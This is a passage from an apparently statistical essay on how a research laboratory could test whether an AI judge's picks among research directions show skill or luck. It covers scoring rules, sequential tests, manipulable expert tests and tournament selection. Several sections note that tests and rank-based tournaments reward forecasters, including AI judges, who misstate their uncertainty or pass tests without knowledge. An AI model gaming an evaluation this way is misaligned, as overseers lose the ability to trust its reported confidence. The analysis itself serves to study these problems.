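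Real election forecasts have been just as hard to rank. Forecasts based on polls came closer to the national vote in 2008 and 2012 than the average forecast based on factors such as the economy, but they did worse in 2016 and 2020. Over the four elections, the average error was 0.9 percentage points for the poll-based forecasts and 1.0 for the others.

### Is the standard too strict?

Grimmer also made the argument in Politico, and the mathematician Jay Daigle replied in *Election predictions can’t be proven*. Daigle (2024) accepts the calculation but objects to the standard of proof: "He's right; but those standards are precisely the problem." He argues that science needs a high standard because later work builds on its findings, but that people make most decisions with less certainty. For example, an investor who waits to know which companies will succeed will invest too late. Daigle suggests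 also looking at a forecaster's record on other questions, such as congressional races, and at the assumptions behind their model.

This reply concedes that presidential results alone cannot establish a forecaster's skill by the usual standard within a useful time, so the case for believing a forecaster rests largely on other evidence. Grimmer and colleagues doubt that success in congressional races or sports carries over to presidential elections, which pose distinct challenges. They accept that theory and sound methods can help rule out implausible forecasts, but not choose among plausible ones. The same disagreement arises when a laboratory wants a judge with a good record on small experiments to advise on a two-year programme.

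Daigle is right that a laboratory can use a judge's advice before it has a significant result. But relaxing the test does not make a short record much more informative. Even if the laboratory let a guesser pass one time in five instead of one time in 20, it would need about 70 decisions, or nearly 15 years' worth, to give a judge who is right 60% of the time an 80% chance of passing.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, who helps to build *The Economist*'s forecast, argues in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) that Grimmer and colleagues throw away information by counting only wins and losses. Forecasting models can predict the vote margin to within a few percentage points. A model that predicts a landslide such as Ronald Reagan's in 1984, when he won about 60% of the two-party vote, has done far more than call a coin flip correctly. Grimmer and colleagues replied that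 a forecaster with 85% accuracy who started in 1980 could not be told apart from the coin-flipping pundit until 2028, and later still if the pundit could recognise obvious winners. Gelman agrees that an informed pundit is hard to beat, since the pundit can repeat the forecast, but still thinks that vote margins would distinguish a good forecast from a coin flip much sooner.

Margins would help a laboratory too, if it could measure how much better one direction did than the other. If these margins follow a bell curve, a judge who is right 60% of the time picks directions that do better by an average of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The laboratory could then detect the judge's edge with about 97 margins instead of 153 right-or-wrong results. It could need even fewer if the judge also predicted which margins would be wide. But each margin requires results from both directions, and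 at the example's rate of 1.2 such decisions a year, collecting 97 would take about 80 years.

Another way to get more evidence from each election is to compare a forecast with betting odds as both change during the campaign. In a reply that Gelman published, the economist Rajiv Sethi pointed to a test in which a virtual trader bets according to a forecast and its profit measures the forecast's accuracy. Sethi expects a trader who followed coin flips to lose heavily. But Gelman later pointed out in *Political prediction and the wisdom of crowds* (2025) that a long series of prices from one national election is still a sample of one, and that the result can depend on a single choice in building the model. Monthly progress reports on one research programme would have the same weakness.

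Berry (2024) is more optimistic, arguing in *It Is Possible to Evaluate Presidential Forecasts in Less than Millennia* that several statistical methods allow timely evaluation and that forecasts that have survived many election cycles are likely to be informative. This fits the table if the forecasts are much better than chance, because a large edge takes few results to detect. Choosing between two good forecasts is much harder, and Gelman agrees with Grimmer and colleagues that past accuracy is almost no help in doing so.

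A short record is more useful for exposing exaggerated claims. In *Why forecast an election that's too close to call?* (2024), Gelman notes that past results can rule out extremely overconfident forecasts, such as those that gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance of winning in 2016. Suppose a developer claims its AI judge is right 90% of the time. A judge that good would get six or fewer decisions right out of ten only 1.3% of the time, while a guesser would do so 83% of the time. Ten decisions would take the laboratory about two years, plus the wait for results, and would give it a good chance of finding out if the developer's judge was only guessing.

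## How much does it help to score stated probabilities?

Scoring stated probabilities can separate skill from luck after far fewer resolved decisions than counting right and wrong calls, provided the judge is much surer of some calls than of others and that confidence is justified. If the judge is equally sure of every call, the probabilities add nothing to the count.

### What a wrong probability costs

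Suppose an event has a true chance p of happening and a forecaster puts it at q. With probability p the event happens and the Brier score is (1 − q)². Otherwise the score is q². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

(Both sides multiply out to p − 2pq + q².) The term p(1 − p) remains even if the forecaster knows the true chance. The term (q − p)², which MacKay calls the penalty, is the extra loss from being wrong about that chance.

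The penalty grows with the square of the error, so small errors in a stated probability add little to the expected score. An error of 20 percentage points adds 0.04, one of 10 adds 0.01, and one of 5 adds 0.0025. On a question with even odds, the expected score is 0.25 even when the stated probability is exactly right.

Luck changes the score on any single question by much more than this. A forecaster who says 60% about a fair coin scores 0.16 if it lands the way they favored and 0.36 if it doesn't. The average is 0.26, so the penalty is 0.01, but each score is 0.10 away from the average. Over 100 questions, the typical effect of luck on the average score shrinks to 0.01, the same size as the penalty. At that point, MacKay calculates, the forecaster who is off by 10 points still has a 16% chance of a better score than someone who knows the true chances. After 400 questions, the chance is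 about 2%.

### Comparing two forecasters

In practice nobody knows the true chances, so a laboratory has to compare one forecaster with another. If they say q and q′, and X is 1 or 0 depending on the outcome, their scores on that question differ by

(X − q′)² − (X − q)² = (q′ − q)(q′ + q − 2X)

Only X depends on luck, and its standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the standard deviation of the difference in scores on one question is at most the gap between the two forecasts. MacKay concludes that if the root mean square gap between two forecasters' forecasts is δ, the difference between their average scores over N independent questions has a standard deviation of at most δ/√N.

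With 100 questions and forecasts that typically differ by 0.1, the bound is 0.01. MacKay's rule of thumb that a margin of 0.02 is convincing comes from this bound. But a perfect forecaster's expected lead over a rival who is off by 0.1 is 0.01, and the perfect forecaster would win by 0.02 or more only about 16% of the time.

The number of questions needed follows in the same way as for right-or-wrong calls. On near-even questions, a perfect forecaster's expected lead over one who is off by δ is δ², and the standard deviation of that lead is about δ/√N. For a 5% test with 80% power, the lead has to be 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard deviations, so

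N = (2.487/δ)²

| Rival's error (δ) | Expected lead in Brier score | Questions needed | Years at 4.8 results a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 2,470 | 515 |
| 10 points | 0.01 | 618 | 129 |
| 20 points | 0.04 | 155 | 32 |
| 30 points | 0.09 | 69 | 14 |

The last three rows are almost the same as those for judges who are right 55%, 60% and 65% of the time, because an error of δ in a forecaster's probabilities leaves a gap of only δ/2 to detect. For example, if one forecaster always says 50% and another always says 60%, their scores tie when 55% of the events happen. Showing that the first is better therefore requires distinguishing a rate of 50% from a rate of 55%, which is as hard as distinguishing a judge who is right 55% of the time from a guesser.

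### When probabilities beat a count

A judge who is right 60% of the time and says 60% every time gets a Brier score of 0.16 for each right call and 0.36 for each wrong one, so the scores contain the same information as the count of right calls. Yet showing that this judge's average score is better than the 0.25 of someone who always says 50% takes about 600 decisions, compared with 153 using the count.

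The count tests whether the judge's picks are better than guesses. The Brier comparison tests whether the stated probabilities are better than saying 50% every time, and a judge who says 60% has to be right more than 55% of the time to pass. If a laboratory only needs to know which direction to fund, the count is enough. If it will also stake more money when the judge is more confident, it needs the Brier comparison, which is harder to pass.

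Another judge might also be right 60% of the time overall, but know when to be confident. On a quarter of the calls, this judge says 90% and is right 90% of the time. On the rest, the judge says 50% and is guessing. Telling this judge from a guesser still takes about 153 decisions if every call counts, but if the laboratory decides in advance to count only the confident calls, it needs eight of them. A guesser gets seven or more out of eight right 3.5% of the time, while this judge does so 81% of the time. It takes about 32 decisions to collect eight confident calls, which cuts the wait from 32 years to less than seven.

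Comparing this judge's Brier score with 0.25 would take roughly 75 decisions, again because that test is stricter. The judge's discrimination is 0.04, close to the 0.037 that Open Philanthropy's staff achieved, so the example doesn't assume an exceptional forecaster. But it assumes that the skill is concentrated in a few calls that the judge can identify beforehand. A laboratory can't know in advance whether that is true of its own judges, but it loses little by asking for probabilities, since it can always convert them to right and wrong calls.

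Probabilities are also necessary for comparing forecasters who always favour the same side, like the election forecasters who said 85% and 89%.

### Two estimates from forecasting tournaments

These formulas assume questions with probabilities near 50%. Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* describes a simulation with a wider range of probabilities. Each of its 1,000 runs drew 1,000 true probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 and generated an outcome for each. A perfect forecaster reported the true probabilities. Four others reported them with random noise, each with more than the last. The simulation added the noise to the log odds, where a move from 94.5% to 99.5% is much bigger than one from 50% to 55%.

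The simulation used the log score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower scores are better. The perfect forecaster averaged 0.501 and the noisiest 0.581. The second-noisiest forecaster's probabilities were off by 6.5 percentage points on average.

Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard test found a significant difference less than half the time. Over 50 questions, the noisiest forecaster beat the perfect one about 8% of the time, and the second-noisiest about 24%. A commenter got similar figures from simple binomial arithmetic. If events have a 45% chance and one forecaster says 45% while the other says 55%, the worse forecaster will look better 24% of the time after 51 questions and 8% after 201.

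Another commenter asked whether anyone should care about a difference too small to show up in 100 questions. The reply was that being consistently off by ten points does matter. For a laboratory, ten points rarely matter when one direction is far ahead, but they can reverse the choice when two directions are close, which is when it is most likely to want a judge.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, made a similar calculation for AI agents that forecast events on Polymarket, a prediction market. Their baseline is the market price. For near-even questions, their formula reduces to

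n = (2.487 × gap / edge)²

where the gap is how far the agent's forecasts typically are from the market price and the edge is how much better its average Brier score is. They assume a gap of 0.15. An edge of 0.02 then takes 348 predictions, and an edge of 0.01 takes 1,392, four times as many.

The arithmetic is right, but the factor of four assumes that the gap stays at 0.15, so the weaker agent departs from the market by as much as the stronger one but is justified less often. For an agent that knows the true chances, the edge is the square of the gap, so a smaller edge comes with a smaller gap and less noise. It would need about 309 predictions for an edge of 0.02 and 618 for an edge of 0.01, which is twice as many rather than four times.

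Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also simulated 350 predictions by each of several invented agents. The three best beat the market by 0.003 to 0.005, but none of these leads was significant. An agent that answered at random scored 0.139 worse than the market, a gap of about seven standard errors. So a few hundred results are easily enough to identify a forecaster who knows nothing, but too few to rank good ones. At 4.8 results a year, the laboratory in the example would need 72 years to collect 348.

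### Checking the record as it grows

All the tests so far fix the number of decisions in advance. A laboratory that waits years for results will want to check the judge's record as each one arrives. If it accepts the judge the first time the p-value drops below 5%, a guesser will pass far more than 5% of the time, because one lucky stretch is enough.

A sequential test allows for repeated looks at the results. It works like a bettor who starts with one dollar and bets on each of the judge's picks at even odds. MacKay explains that if the bettor expects to be right with probability p, the money grows fastest when the bettor stakes a fraction 2p − 1 of it each time. For a 60% judge that fraction is 20%, so each right call multiplies the money by 1.2 and each wrong call by 0.8. Each result also multiplies the odds that the judge is a 60% judge rather than a guesser by the same factor.

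If the judge is guessing, the bets are fair, so the bank doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 dollars is then at most one in 20, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. The laboratory can therefore check the bank after every result and accept the judge if it reaches 20 dollars, with at most a 5% risk of accepting a guesser.

If the judge really is right 60% of the time, the logarithm of the bank grows on average by

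0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.0201

per call. This growth rate is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data from one source can be told apart from data from another. Since ln 20 is about 3.00, reaching 20 dollars takes about 149 calls on average, or slightly more because the bank usually jumps past 20. A 55% judge takes about 598 and a 70% judge about 36.

These averages are close to the fixed sample sizes, but the fixed test misses one skilled judge in five, while the bettor's bank is certain to reach 20 eventually if the 60% judge keeps making calls. The number of calls needed varies a lot, though. Its standard deviation is about 120, so an unlucky 60% judge could need 300.

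The number of calls needed also depends on the stake. If the bettor stakes 20% on a judge who is right only 55% of the time, the bank does not grow in the long run, and the judge may never pass. Staking 10% raises the average for a 60% judge from 149 calls to about 199, but lets a 55% judge pass in about 598.

To save time, the laboratory can also set a lower limit at which it gives up on the judge. The statistician Abraham Wald devised this kind of test in the 1940s. With a 5% risk of accepting a guesser and an 80% chance of accepting a judge who is right 60% of the time, it takes roughly 95 calls on average for the skilled judge and 66 for a guesser, compared with 153 for the fixed test. For the skilled judge, that cuts the wait from 32 years to about 20. According to *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025), Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the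 same error rates needs fewer calls on average. The paper also proves that, for tests that never give up, the number of results needed is at least proportional to one divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For small edges over guessing, the divergence is about twice the square of the edge, so halving the edge still quadruples the wait.

Stated probabilities help here as before. If the judge says 90% on a quarter of calls, the bettor can stake 80% of the bank on those calls and nothing on the rest. The bank then reaches 20 dollars after about 33 decisions on average.

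The bettor's calculation assumes that the judge's accuracy is constant. Choe and Ramdas (2021) drop that assumption in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*. After each outcome, they compute an interval for the average difference between two forecasters' scores. These intervals form a confidence sequence, which has a 95% chance of containing the true value at all moments at once, whereas an ordinary 95% interval has that chance only at one moment chosen in advance. The method works for any score with fixed limits, such as the Brier score, and allows both the forecasters and the world to change.

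The drawback is a wider range. By the formula for the simplest version, it is at least about 55% wider than an ordinary interval, so the same precision takes at least about 2.4 times as many results. Choe and Ramdas applied a more efficient version to 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. It took thousands of games to establish that betting odds beat FiveThirtyEight's forecasts by a tiny margin, between 0.0006 and 0.0027 in average Brier score.

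Choe and Ramdas's method tests whether one forecaster is better on average, which is usually what a laboratory wants to know. Some other sequential tests check only whether a forecaster was ever better. Choe and Ramdas give the example of a forecaster who would eventually pass such a test by being slightly better on Sundays, despite being much worse the rest of the week.

Another difficulty is that the results of research decisions arrive late. A laboratory that makes 40 decisions a year and waits up to three years for results may have made more than 100 before it learns how the first turned out. Choe and Ramdas offer cautious methods for forecasts made several rounds ahead, but say that building more powerful ones is a challenging problem.

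### Passing a test without knowing anything

The Brier score rewards honesty only if the forecaster wants the best expected score. A forecaster who wants to win a contest or reach a pass mark may do better by saying something else. Near the end of the 2010 World Cup tournament, MacKay was leading, and switched to more cautious probabilities that turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers'. The runner-up had been copying the bookmakers all along, so this protected the lead. In later tournaments some players went all-in on the last matches and finished with a log score of minus infinity. (In a large field the winner may not be the best forecaster anyway, a problem that the mathematician David Aldous has studied with simulations.)

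Economists have asked whether someone who knows nothing can pass a test meant for experts. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, give a simple example. Suppose the test compares a forecaster's average forecast with how often the event happened. The forecaster starts with 50%, then says 100% whenever the forecasts so far add up to less than the number of events, and 0% whenever they add up to more. The two totals never differ by more than a half, so after 50 questions the average forecast is within one percentage point of the observed frequency, whatever the outcomes.

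A proper calibration test is harder to pass without knowledge, because it checks each level of forecast separately. But Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can still pass it, given a long enough record, by choosing forecasts partly at random. Good calibration alone is therefore no evidence that a forecaster knows anything about the events.

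Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that many tests besides calibration have the same problem. Olszewski and Sandroni's 2008 version of the result applies to any test that meets two conditions: it is unlikely to fail a forecaster who states the true probabilities, no matter what process generates the events, and it judges only by the forecasts actually made and the outcomes observed. A completely ignorant forecaster who knows the test and may choose forecasts at random can pass it with almost the same probability as a true expert, whatever the outcomes and however long the record.

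The reason comes from game theory. The test can be treated as a game between the forecaster and an opponent, called nature, who picks the probabilities and tries to make the forecaster fail. By the first condition, a forecaster who knew nature's probabilities would pass the test by stating them. This is still true if nature picks its probabilities at random, because a random mixture of probabilities is just another set of probabilities. So the forecaster has a good reply to each of nature's strategies, and by the minimax theorem a single random strategy does nearly as well against all of them.

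The theorem does not apply to the counting test, because that test breaks the first condition. If every choice is 50-50, an expert who knows this will be right only half the time and will almost always fail. The laboratory accepts that risk so that ignorant judges will also almost always fail. If it shuffles which option comes first, someone who knows nothing about the options will be right half the time whatever strategy they use. The theorem is a reason to avoid tests that check only whether a judge's probabilities are consistent with what happened, and not whether they are better than a baseline.

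There are other ways round it, each with its own condition:

- The tester can demand a complete theory at the start, including what the forecaster would predict after every possible course of events. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, construct a test of this kind that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing. But the same economists prove in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (2009) that, if any theory is allowed, an ignorant forecaster can still avoid exposure for any given number of periods.
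- The tester can restrict the theories. Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2012), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, require the forecaster to name a date by which they will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies. This works if the theory belongs to a class whose parameters one can learn from data, as standard statistical models do.
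- The tester can start with beliefs about which processes are likely. Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, shows that a test can then separate informed from uninformed experts with high probability, as judged by those beliefs. It fails informed experts when the tester would soon have learned the true probabilities anyway.

A laboratory could use the second idea by asking a judge to predict when a research direction will show results and what those results will be. The full theory is less practical, since nobody can write down in advance what they would predict after every possible result.

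### Testing one expert against another

Comparing two forecasters avoids part of the problem. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, prove that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which one, with any desired reliability, within a fixed number of periods. The tester doesn't need to know the true probabilities and looks only at forecasts actually made. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017), in *On comparison of expert*, explain the one exception, which is that the test may fail to pick the informed expert if the other's forecasts were close to the informed ones, though the choice then matters less.

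The test divides the probability that one expert gave to the whole sequence of outcomes by the probability that the other gave it. The bettor's bank measured the same kind of ratio. Bluffing against someone who states the true probabilities amounts to making bets that are at best fair. An ignorant rival therefore has at most a one in 20 chance of ever looking 20 times better supported than that person, whatever strategy the rival uses.

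Kavaler and Smorodinsky show that a version of this test is essentially the only one that treats both experts alike, never picks the wrong expert when one of them has the correct model, and gives an expert some chance of being declared better informed if something happens that only the other expert had called impossible. Their version needs an endless record and may not reach a verdict. It is certain to find the correct expert only if the two sets of forecasts differ so much that an endless record would separate them completely, and Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove that no test can guarantee more. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) develops a likelihood-ratio test for finite records.

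These results assume that one of the two experts knows the truth. If neither does, the test still produces a leader, who may know very little. A laboratory would therefore be sensible to include a simple baseline, such as the base rate, in the comparison.

They also assume that the outcome of every forecast is observed, which is not true when a laboratory funds A and never tries B. Babichenko (2026) studies this case in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*. A decision-maker repeatedly chooses an option, an adviser recommends one, and an observer sees only how the chosen option turned out. Either the decision-maker or the adviser has all the other's information and more. Babichenko assumes that each cares only about being the one the observer finally selects.

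If two judges choose at the same time, a scoring method exists that identifies the better-informed one in the long run, even if the options change each time. If one sees the other's choice first, no such method exists in general. An exception is a series of yes-or-no decisions about risky projects, where a method exists if the adviser speaks first but not if the decision-maker does. A laboratory that wants to compare an AI judge with its research director should therefore have both write down their choices before either sees the other's.

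Even then, testing can make decisions worse. Babichenko proves that with two options, no scoring method can both identify the better-informed party and guarantee more than half the benefit of the best decisions. Choosing at random already achieves half. The decision-maker can win the test by choosing options that reveal its better information instead of those most likely to succeed. If both parties chose what they thought best, the observer could not tell from the results whether the adviser's choices would have been better. Real decision-makers also care how their projects turn out, so the loss would probably be smaller in practice.

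## What do related decisions, rare successes and many candidates do to the sample?

The figure of 153 decisions for a judge who is right 60% of the time assumes that the results are independent, that a guesser is right half the time, and that the laboratory picked the judge before seeing any results. In practice, research decisions often depend on the same few beliefs about the future, most ambitious projects fail, and a laboratory may choose its judge from dozens of AI models.

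### Decisions that share an assumption

Suppose a judge believes that highly capable AI will arrive within three years. That belief favours studying today's systems over a theoretical programme that needs ten years, and hiring experienced researchers over training students. Many of these decisions will succeed together if the belief is right and fail together if it is wrong, so fifty of them may be closer to a few large bets than to fifty separate ones.

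How much this matters depends on the correlation ρ between any two of the judge's results, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. Let each result have variance σ² (the square of its standard deviation). The variance of the sum of n results consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², two for each pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

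The average of m independent results has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is the effective sample size, the number of independent decisions that would carry as much information as the n related ones. For 50 decisions with a correlation of 0.2, it is 50/10.8, or about 4.6.

| Correlation | 50 decisions are worth | 500 decisions are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
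| 0.01 | 33.6 | 83.5 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 14.5 | 19.3 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5 |

The effective number of independent decisions can't exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between every pair of decisions. If ρ is 0.2, a sample of any size is equivalent to at most five independent decisions.

The correlation between calls can be near 0.2 even when fewer than half of them depend on the same belief. Suppose that 22 of a judge's 50 calls follow from a belief about when capable AI will arrive, that the belief has an even chance of being right, and that the other 28 calls are coin flips. The average correlation between two calls is then 0.19. A guesser who flips a separate coin for each of 50 calls gets 32 or more right about 3% of the time, so 32 would be the pass mark for a 5% test. The judge with the belief passes about 48% of the time, because if the belief is right,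 the judge needs only ten of the other 28 calls to be right.

This judge made one lucky assumption and applied it consistently, which the counting test doesn't protect against. The test protects a laboratory against someone who guesses afresh each time, because that person's results are independent even if all the outcomes depend on the arrival of capable AI.

Grimmer and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why state results add so little to the record of a presidential forecaster. If a forecaster calls N states in each of T elections, and calls in the same election have correlation ρ, the variance of the measured accuracy is

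σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T

Adding states shrinks only the first term. With a correlation of 0.2, the 51 results from one election would provide about as much information as 4.6 independent results. Adding counties would help even less, because forecasting errors in neighbouring counties tend to be more alike. Many states are also so easy to call that they reveal little about anyone's skill. Grimmer and colleagues also warn that a forecaster can do better on the average state but worse on the national result, which depends heavily on a few large, close states. Similarly, a judge could be right about nine small research decisions and wrong about the one that took most of the budget.

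Adding groups of decisions helps if the groups don't share assumptions. If the laboratory's 4.8 usable decisions a year have a correlation of 0.2 within each year but none between years, validating the 60% judge takes about 269 decisions instead of 153, or 56 years instead of 32. The 56-year estimate is probably optimistic, since a belief about AI timelines can last longer than a year.

Pooling results from many laboratories that use the same AI judge also helps less, because the same assumptions would affect its judgments at every laboratory. A correlation of only 0.05 between decisions would make 153 pooled decisions about as informative as 18 independent ones.

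A laboratory can reduce the problem by asking the judge for a separate forecast of when capable AI will arrive, and scoring that forecast once. It can then ask which direction would be better if capable AI arrives within three years, and which would be better if it doesn't. Only one of those two answers can be scored, but a wrong forecast about timing will no longer lower the score on every other judgment.

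### When most bets fail

Many research bets are long shots. Suppose that 5% of a laboratory's ambitious projects succeed and that a judge can raise the rate to 10%. The formula for a baseline other than a coin flip gives

n = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.10 × 0.90))/0.05]² ≈ 150

At 4.8 results a year, that takes 31 years. Over that time, the laboratory would expect seven or eight successes from its usual choices and 15 from the judge's.

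Short records often contain no successes. Twenty bets that each have a 5% chance of success will all fail 36% of the time, and the better judge's twenty bets will all fail 12% of the time. A record with no successes is therefore about three times as likely without the better judge's skill as with it, which is only weak evidence against the judge.

The number of successes matters more than the number of bets. If only 1% of projects succeed and the judge doubles that, the laboratory needs about 790 bets to detect the improvement. At the usual rate, those bets would include about eight successes, roughly the same number as before. A smaller improvement takes far longer to detect. An increase from 5% to 7.5% takes about 540 bets, or 112 years.

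If a judge chooses between two options that each independently have a 5% chance of success, at least one will succeed 9.75% of the time, so even a judge with perfect foresight wouldn't quite double the success rate. A judge who picks the right option in three-quarters of the cases where exactly one would succeed raises the rate to only 7.4%, and the laboratory would need about 590 bets to detect that improvement.

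Trying both options would give a clearer comparison. The laboratory would then need only 23 pairs in which exactly one option succeeded. But fewer than one pair in ten would turn out that way, so it would have to try both options in about 240 pairs.

### When a few results are worth more than all the rest

Counting successes gives a useful tool the same weight as a breakthrough. A laboratory might prefer to add up the value of all the projects the judge chose, but that total can depend largely on a few of them.

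Such averages can be noisy even in very large samples, as advertising experiments show. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 field experiments with large American retailers and brokerages. Most reached millions of customers, and the advertisements cost $2.8 million in total. Yet the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a typical result could not be used to distinguish a profitable campaign from one that lost most of its money.

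An advertisement costs little per person, so a small rise in sales is enough to pay for it. But customers' spending varies widely, and Lewis and Rao often found a standard deviation ten times the average. With that much variation, a retailer would need about 250,000 customers to detect a 5% rise, even if it already knew its average sales exactly. Lewis and Rao conclude that an informative experiment can easily need more than 10 million person-weeks of data.

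A laboratory will never have millions of research bets, and its payoffs could vary just as much. Suppose one project in 20 succeeds, and that 19 of every 20 successes are worth one unit while the other is worth 100. Breakthroughs then account for only one project in 400 but 84% of the total value, and the standard deviation is about 17 times the average. If the judge doubles the rate of both kinds of success, showing that the average value has risen takes roughly 2,300 bets, compared with 150 for the count of successes. (Even the 2,300 is only a rough figure, because the bell curve is a poor guide when so much depends on about six breakthroughs.)

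About 95% of runs of 20 ordinary bets would contain no breakthrough. Most short records would therefore make the laboratory's strategy look worse than it is, while a few would make it look far better. Some distributions with even heavier tails have an infinite standard deviation, and these formulas don't work for them.

A laboratory can get a steadier score by counting successes or by capping the value of any single project, but a judge who is skilled at finding breakthroughs then gets little credit for it. Breakthroughs may be the main reason to fund ambitious research, so I expect many laboratories to find the steadier score unsatisfying.

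### The best record out of many

If 100 people each make ten decisions by flipping a coin, there is a 66% chance that at least one of them gets nine or more right. Nine out of ten would be statistically significant for a single judge chosen in advance, but luck alone would usually produce a score that high among 100 judges.

The candidates can also be combinations of models, instructions and debate rules. A developer might try 100 of them on the same ten resolved decisions and keep the best one. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of candidates, which gives 0.05% each. Even ten correct out of ten would then fail, because a guesser gets that result once in 1,024 attempts, or about 0.1% of the time. A judge who is right 60% of the time would need about 424 decisions instead of 153. Alternatively, the developer can use the old decisions to choose a candidate and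 then test only that candidate on new ones. That test needs only the usual 153 decisions, but the developer has to wait for them to be resolved.

Even when candidates differ greatly in skill, the winner may not be among the best. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and 100 questions. The true probabilities ran from 5% to 95% in steps of ten percentage points. Each contestant's stated probabilities were off by a fixed amount, from zero for the best contestant to almost 30 percentage points for the worst, and whether they were too high or too low was random on each question.

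In one-on-one comparisons, a contestant with an error of 10 points beat one with an error of 15 points 78% of the time. But the very best never won the whole tournament, and the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant.

The best contestants all gave nearly the same forecasts, so they got nearly the same score. Contestants whose forecasts were off by about ten percentage points scored worse on average, but their forecasts differed from one another. There were so many of them that some were bound to err mostly in the direction of what happened. For example, if every event has a 50% chance, a perfect forecaster always gets a Brier score of 0.25, while Aldous estimates that the winning score would be around 0.23.

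The effect fades when even the best contestants make sizeable errors. When Aldous reran the simulation with the smallest error raised to 5, 10 and then 15 points, the more accurate contestants soon became the most likely winners, though less reliably than one might guess. This milder version seems more relevant to research strategy than the paradox itself, because nobody there is likely to be consistently within a few points of the true chances.

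Aldous also points out that the model assumes contestants' errors are independent. People who judge the same incomplete evidence tend to be wrong in the same direction, so real forecasts would be less scattered than in the model. AI judges built from the same language model probably share errors even more.

In *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup*, Inácio, Izbicki and colleagues (2020) avoided this assumption by using real forecasts from a contest. They took the 57 participants who had forecast all 64 matches, supposed that the contest winner's probabilities were exactly right, and simulated the tournament 100,000 times. The contest winner, now the best forecaster by definition, came first in only 28% of the simulations and would have needed about 576 matches for a 95% chance of coming first.

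A strategy of copying whoever was leading before each match finished 40th out of 71, whereas a simple average of everyone's forecasts finished around 12th. This was only one tournament, but it suggests that a laboratory with several promising judges and a short record may do better to average their forecasts than to follow the current leader.

Choosing by rank also encourages the kind of gambling MacKay saw in the football tournaments. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) simulated a five-question tournament in which a perfect forecaster who reported honestly finished in the top three 13.5% of the time. Misstating its uncertainty on two questions raised that to 17.3%. The incentive to distort a forecast became much weaker after about ten questions. A developer who keeps only the top few AI judges after a handful of decisions may therefore unintentionally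 select reckless ones.

### Where skill has lasted

Some forecasters keep outperforming others when there are enough questions. The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led in a US intelligence research agency's forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers forecast events such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a given date.

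Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 of these volunteers over two years and 199 questions. After the first 25 questions closed, they picked the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters, who had attempted an average of only 15 questions each. The two groups stayed about half a standard deviation apart for the rest of the two years, a gap that would have disappeared if early success had been pure luck.

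The study also measured how consistent people's scores were across questions, on a scale where pure luck gives about 0 and perfect consistency gives 1. The result was 0.88, which is high but depends on having many questions. The average participant attempted 121. If the 0.88 applies to a record of that length, the standard formula implies a consistency of about 0.75 for 50 questions and 0.38 for ten. The typical correlation between people's scores on one question and their scores on another would be only about 0.06.

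Each year the Good Judgment Project put its top 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept that status the following year. Across all forecasters, the correlation between one year's performance and the next was 0.65.

The 70% is surprisingly high. If scores followed a bell curve and had a correlation of 0.65 from one year to the next, only about 27% of the top 2% would stay there. Working in elite teams may explain much of the difference, since teamwork also improved accuracy among ordinary volunteers. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". Their later results therefore don't show how well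 they would have done without the project's help.

Aldous suggests examining the assumption that a good tournament result is strong evidence of ability. The lasting gap between ordinary volunteers partly addresses this doubt, because it doesn't depend on the elite teams. But the project had an unusually good supply of results. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, recommend the same approach to anyone with the resources: start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and pick the top 2%. At 4.8 results a year, the laboratory would need about 21 years to collect 100.

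### Why fund managers look different

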